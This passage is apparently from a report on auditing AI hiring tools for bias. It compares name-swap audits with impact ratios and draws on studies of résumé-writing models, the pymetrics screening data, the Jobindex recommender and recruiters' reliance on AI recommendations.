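The cues can also come from a language model that helps write the application. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave several models 30 real but anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company. Each profile appeared under 40 names, half men's and half women's, and half German and half Turkish. Each model wrote a full résumé for all 1,200 combinations. Since the profiles stayed the same, any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés had to come from how the writing model responded to the name.

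The researchers then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, which are common in German. For example, they changed *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from the remaining words whether a résumé had originally had a man's or a woman's name, and tested it on profiles not used in training. Random guessing would be right half the time.

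| Model that wrote the résumés | Man's or woman's name | German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Much of the difference came from a few words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, more often in women's résumés. In men's résumés, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. The neutralising step replaced *Fachmann* and its female form with one shared term, but that term still indicated a man because the models seldom used either form for women. Turkish names had almost no detectable effect on the text, and even with the largest Qwen model tested, they could be identified only 56.6% of the time.

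An applicant who gives a chatbot a name when asking it to write a résumé could therefore get wording that signals gender to the next model that reads it. The same could happen when an employer's software rewrites or summarises applications before it hides the names. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the prompt. The signal may be weaker in real applications, because the models in their study had to invent details that the profiles lacked, which gave them more freedom than polishing an existing résumé would. Those models are also several generations old.

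### Recovering a trait is not the same as using it

The figures of 75.7% and 87.7% measure only how much information the text contains, not bias. In *Beyond the Name*, models that could identify an applicant's background gave almost the same score whatever that background was. Gaebler and colleagues' redacted applications still contained clues to race and sex, so it was unclear whether those clues had affected the ratings.

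A model can also respond to a cue without recognising the group associated with it. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, OLMo2-7B did this with African American dialect. An auditor who only asked the model to guess each user's race would have wrongly concluded that the dialect was harmless.

To find out whether a cue affects decisions, the auditor has to change the cue and compare the scores, as in a name-swap audit. With the German résumés, the auditor would replace *Fachkraft* with *Fachmann* in some applications and do the reverse in others, then have a screening agent score both versions. If the scores differed, the wording would put one sex at a disadvantage even in an anonymous application. Leininger and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that their results are not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring.

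## Whether either audit predicts disparities in real hiring

An employer that commissions an audit usually wants to know how its system will treat future applicants, but neither kind of audit measures that directly. A name-swap audit measures how a model responded to applications the auditor chose, and an impact ratio describes outcomes for people who have already applied. No published study appears to have tested whether either one predicts a language model's later selection rates. The available evidence comes from other screening software, laboratory experiments and field experiments that covered part of the hiring process.

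### What a test of prediction would require

To test whether an audit predicts disparities in hiring, the auditor would have to record its result before the employer starts using the system, then compare it with selection rates among later applicants for the same job. The model, prompt and cut-off would have to stay the same throughout. A match in one job could be luck, so a researcher would need dozens of jobs to see whether those with worse audit results also had larger disparities later.

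The audit also has to do better than a guess. Suppose 100 jobs use a system and 10 of them later show adverse impact. An auditor who declared every job safe would be right 90% of the time and would miss every problem. A useful audit might look like this invented one:

| | Adverse impact later | No adverse impact later |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged the job | 6 | 14 |
| Auditor did not flag the job | 4 | 76 |

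This auditor is right about only 82 jobs, but the flags still help the employer decide which jobs to check first. A flagged job has a 30% chance of adverse impact, compared with 5% for an unflagged one.

Testing whether an audit predicts disparities in real hiring is difficult because employers react to the results. An employer that gets a bad result may change the prompt or drop the model, and then nobody learns whether the audit's prediction was right. Researchers could withhold the results until the hiring round ends, but few employers would want to use a system whose audit they weren't allowed to read.

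Most research doesn't test whether audit results predict disparities in real hiring. Roy and colleagues point out that audits often report which groups a model associates with which occupations, without establishing that these associations affect decisions. Studies that do examine decisions, such as Gao's, usually record the model's answer but don't track whether applicants get interviews.

### Four million applications to 156 employers

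The largest study of outcomes is the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues. It covers 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics assessed applicants with 12 or 16 online games, not with a language model. The games were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

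The models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. Positions received about 2,400 applications each, so an employer was unlikely to consider anyone the software had not recommended.

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race. When the researchers pooled these applicants across all positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. They then applied the strict test described earlier (a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96), with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, to each position with at least 30 applicants of known race.

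| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

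The last column covers the positions that still showed adverse impact after correction. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. In the paper, the 26% is a share of Black applicants' applications, but the researchers' summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives it as a share of the applicants themselves. The paper's figure for Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.7%.

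Chance probably accounts for some of these results. Each position's comparison group is whichever group had the highest rate, which exaggerates gaps even after a correction for the number of positions. But the same procedure flagged 82 positions for Black applicants and only 6 for Hispanic applicants, who were nearly as numerous. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference.

The study also covers only recommendations, and the researchers don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired. Some employers saw three colours or five tiers instead of a yes or no. The researchers had no measure of which applicants would have done the job well, so they can't say how much of the disparity an employer could justify. They also expect their figures to understate the problem, partly because many applicants did not report their race.

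The data also show repeated rejection of the same applicants, a harm that neither audit measures. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In Kline and colleagues' correspondence study, repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. The difference may arise because one vendor screened all the pymetrics applicants and reused their game results for up to 330 days. At least 42 of its models served more than one company. An audit of one employer's system cannot detect repeated rejections across employers because it doesn't follow applicants from one to the next.

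### What the pooled ratio and a name swap would have predicted

There were two reasons to expect few disparities at pymetrics. Its own researchers had published pooled selection rates and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. The company also tried to remove bias from each model it built. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

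An employer relying on either assurance would have been wrong about one in ten of the positions tested. Bommasani and colleagues did not compare each model's results in development with its results in use, so this does not fully test prediction. One plausible explanation for the failure is that the applicants differed from the people whose data the company had used to check the model.

Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities because opposite gaps can cancel out. This can also happen within an occupational group. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Yet six other groups, including management and law, contained positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

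A name-swap audit would have predicted no disparity for any position, because the models never saw a name. The whole gap came from the content term, which here was game results. The audit would still have looked accurate, because 690 of the 772 positions had no disparity.

This proves that a language model with no name effect can still produce a disparity, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Eightfold's test comes closer to answering that question, because eight of the nine general-purpose language models it tested had impact ratios below four-fifths even though they were given no names.

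A pooled result was also misleading at a public employment agency in Barcelona. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 of the agency's records from 2017 to 2022, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. Staff used software from another company to search for and shortlist candidates. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women had an impact ratio of 0.786 at the shortlisting stage, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77.

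The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio could not have shown this absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

### From the audit to the next applicants

Selection rates can change even if the software doesn't. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has compared the text of each job advertisement with the CVs and given recruiters a list of 100 candidates.

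Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. If recruiters had contacted the top recommended candidates, women would have been selected at 0.70 times the rate of men. This ratio rose by about 0.002 a month, or between 0.05 and 0.06 over the whole period, even though nobody retrained the recommender. They suggest it rose because the mix of people in the database changed. The increase is small, but it would be enough to raise a ratio of 0.77 above the four-fifths threshold.

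Changing the cut-off can have a much larger effect. With the bell curves used earlier, the same scores give a ratio of 0.80 when half of group A advances, but 0.62 when only the top 10% of group A advances. A published ratio is therefore a poor forecast for an employer that is more selective than the one in the audit.

The measured effect of a name also depends on the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit results depend more on how the auditor builds the test than on demographic bias. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, a simple prompt produced almost no racial gap, but adding a company description produced a gap of several percentage points. An employer therefore can't assume that a vendor's audit of a generic prompt applies to the employer's own prompt.

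A model update can also make an audit's prediction wrong, and an employer can't know in advance whether it will. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial name effect changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so correcting for the first model's bias would have made the second model's bias worse. The effect was close to zero in both later models, so an audit of one would have predicted the other's result well.

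### What recruiters do with a recommendation

A screening agent often only advises recruiters. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. An audit's ability to predict who gets an interview therefore depends on how closely recruiters follow the agent's recommendations.

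Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. Each participant completed four rounds. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships in student or cultural groups signalled race. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round, but in the other three they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system.

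The researchers set the recommendations themselves. In the moderate condition, they copied the rates at which three embedding models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. In the severe condition, they recommended candidates from only one racial group. Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate always picked more from one group than from the other. The table covers high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

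| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. Results for low-status jobs were similar. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

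If recruiters behaved this way, bias in the agent's recommendations would predict bias in interviews well. But the experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation, and the time limit discouraged them from looking more closely. A recruiter would have more reason to object if the agent preferred a weaker candidate. Most participants were also not professional recruiters.

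The Danish recruiters had more freedom. They could pick people from the recommended list, search the database themselves, or do both, and their choices differed considerably from the software's. The first four rows below cover the 37,070 jobs for which they looked at the recommendations, and the last row covers the 21,695 for which they didn't.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
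| The software's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| People contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| People contacted after a further search | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

An auditor who tested only the software would have predicted a ratio well below four-fifths, but the ratio for the people contacted was above it. Kaya and Bogers credit human oversight and argue that recruiters do better after seeing the recommendations. The second claim is less well supported, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and difficulty of the job. The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs involved.

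These ratios also pool many occupations, although women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The online participants chose from five people under time pressure, while the Danish recruiters could look elsewhere and could not see candidates' names, photographs or sex. Other research is also mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which people discriminated more with algorithmic recommendations than without them, and others in which following an algorithm led to better or less conventional hires. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment in which people received gender-balanced candidate lists. The lists reduced gender bias in some professions but not in those where people had strong preferences.

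An employer can measure its recruiters' impact ratio separately, because the ratios for successive steps multiply. If the agent's ratio is 0.80 and recruiters then choose group B at 1.1 times group A's rate, the overall ratio is 0.88. At 0.9 times, it is 0.72. An audit of the agent alone would give 0.80 in both cases.

### Field experiments with real applicants

Two recent experiments used AI on applicants for real jobs. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned most applicants to record answers to interview questions. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews.

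The tool is partly a language model, though an old one. It turns speech into text, processes the text with a model based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and predicts the ratings that human experts would give. It doesn't analyse faces or voices, and nobody tells it the applicant's race or sex. The researchers compared the top quarter of applicants according to each set of scores:

| | Share of people interviewed | Share of recruiters' top quarter | Share of AI's top quarter |
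|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.85 for women with the recruiters' scores and about 0.64 for men with the AI's. White and Asian applicants together have a ratio of about 0.79 with the AI's scores. A name-swap audit would probably have missed the disparities in the AI's scores, because the tool scored only what applicants said in their answers.

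The AI's preference for women and minorities doesn't by itself show that its scores were wrong. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Both scores were weak predictors, and getting a job doesn't show that someone does it well. The researchers also drew up these shortlists themselves, so the lists show how the scores could affect groups, not whom an employer chose.

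The recorded interviews also changed who stayed in the process. Among applicants who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, with no clear difference between men and women. Among those asked to record an interview, 40% completed it, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to than men. That gap gives women an impact ratio of roughly 0.88 for this step. An audit that starts with completed interviews would omit this gap and could report that women do better than men.

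Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) tested AI as an interviewer, with human recruiters making every hiring decision. The experiment covered about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and some could choose. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. The 2026 version reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

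The finding closest to a group outcome is from a survey of applicants, in which reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with the AI. On a page from his business school, Chicago Booth, Jabarian takes this as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some biases found in other studies. But applicants can't see how recruiters treated everyone else, so fewer complaints don't establish that men and women received offers at more equal rates. The headline results on offers don't show this either, because they are averages for all applicants.

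The experiment does show that recruiters can change how they evaluate applicants when an AI conducts the interviews. They gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed, but put less weight on those scores and more on a language test. If one group tends to do worse on that test, the new weighting could widen a hiring gap even if the AI treats everyone alike, and an audit of the AI would not detect this.

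### What a name effect forecasts

If the system doesn't change, a name-swap audit can predict how the model will respond to similar names on similar applications, and roughly what would happen if the employer hid the names. The Texas teacher study is consistent with the audit's use for predicting the effect of hiding names, since the name effects were small and redaction barely changed the impact ratios. But both tests used the same applications, so the study didn't test whether the audit could predict results for new applicants.

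The average effect on real applicants may be smaller than the audit's estimate, because auditors choose names that strongly signal a group. Suppose a distinctively Black name lowers an applicant's chance of selection by 3 percentage points and other names have no effect. If 19% of Black applicants have such names, about the share Gaddis found among children in New York State, names would lower Black applicants' overall selection rate by about 0.6 points, though the reduction would still be 3 points for those with distinctive names. If other names also signalled race to the model, the average reduction would be larger.

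A name effect doesn't predict the full gap in selection rates between groups, or even its direction, because the rest of the application can outweigh it. A name effect of zero therefore gives an employer little reason to expect equal selection rates. A large name effect is more useful as a warning, because some applicants would receive a different decision under a different name even if the groups' overall rates turned out equal.

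### What last year's impact ratio forecasts

If the system, job and type of applicant stay the same, last year's impact ratio is probably a better forecast of this year's than a name-swap audit, because it includes everything that affected selection. But chance affects the ratio in both years. Suppose 120 of 400 applicants from group A and 45 of 200 from group B advanced last year. The impact ratio is 0.75, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.152, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.01.

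A forecast needs a wider range than that. This year's ratio will have a chance error of its own, and with the same number of applicants the two errors combine to

√(0.152² + 0.152²) ≈ 0.215

The range for this year's ratio is then 0.49 to 1.14, even if nothing about the system or the applicants has changed, so an employer whose ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.90 can't conclude that it has fixed a problem.

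An impact ratio measured for one type of job is much less useful for another. At pymetrics, the ratios for Black applicants ranged from 0.65 in architecture and engineering to 0.94 in sales, though the first figure comes from only eight positions. The vendor and most of the games were the same, but the models and applicants differed. An employer that moves a screening agent from sales jobs to engineering jobs should treat it as untested.

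Changing the model can matter as much. In Eightfold's comparison, the lowest racial impact ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across ten systems that scored the same candidates for the same jobs. An employer that switches systems therefore can't reuse its old ratio. It can calculate a new one by having the new system score last year's applications and counting who would have advanced, provided it still has the applications and the demographic data and may lawfully use them for this.

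Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they had pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants with 495 of its models, although they were studying repeated rejection, not impact ratios. Pymetrics's software gives the same answer every time, but an employer using a language model would need to repeat the scoring to see how much the ratio varies from run to run, using the new prompt and the cut-off it plans to adopt. The resulting ratio is still only an estimate for last year's applicants, and recruiters may respond differently to the new system's recommendations.
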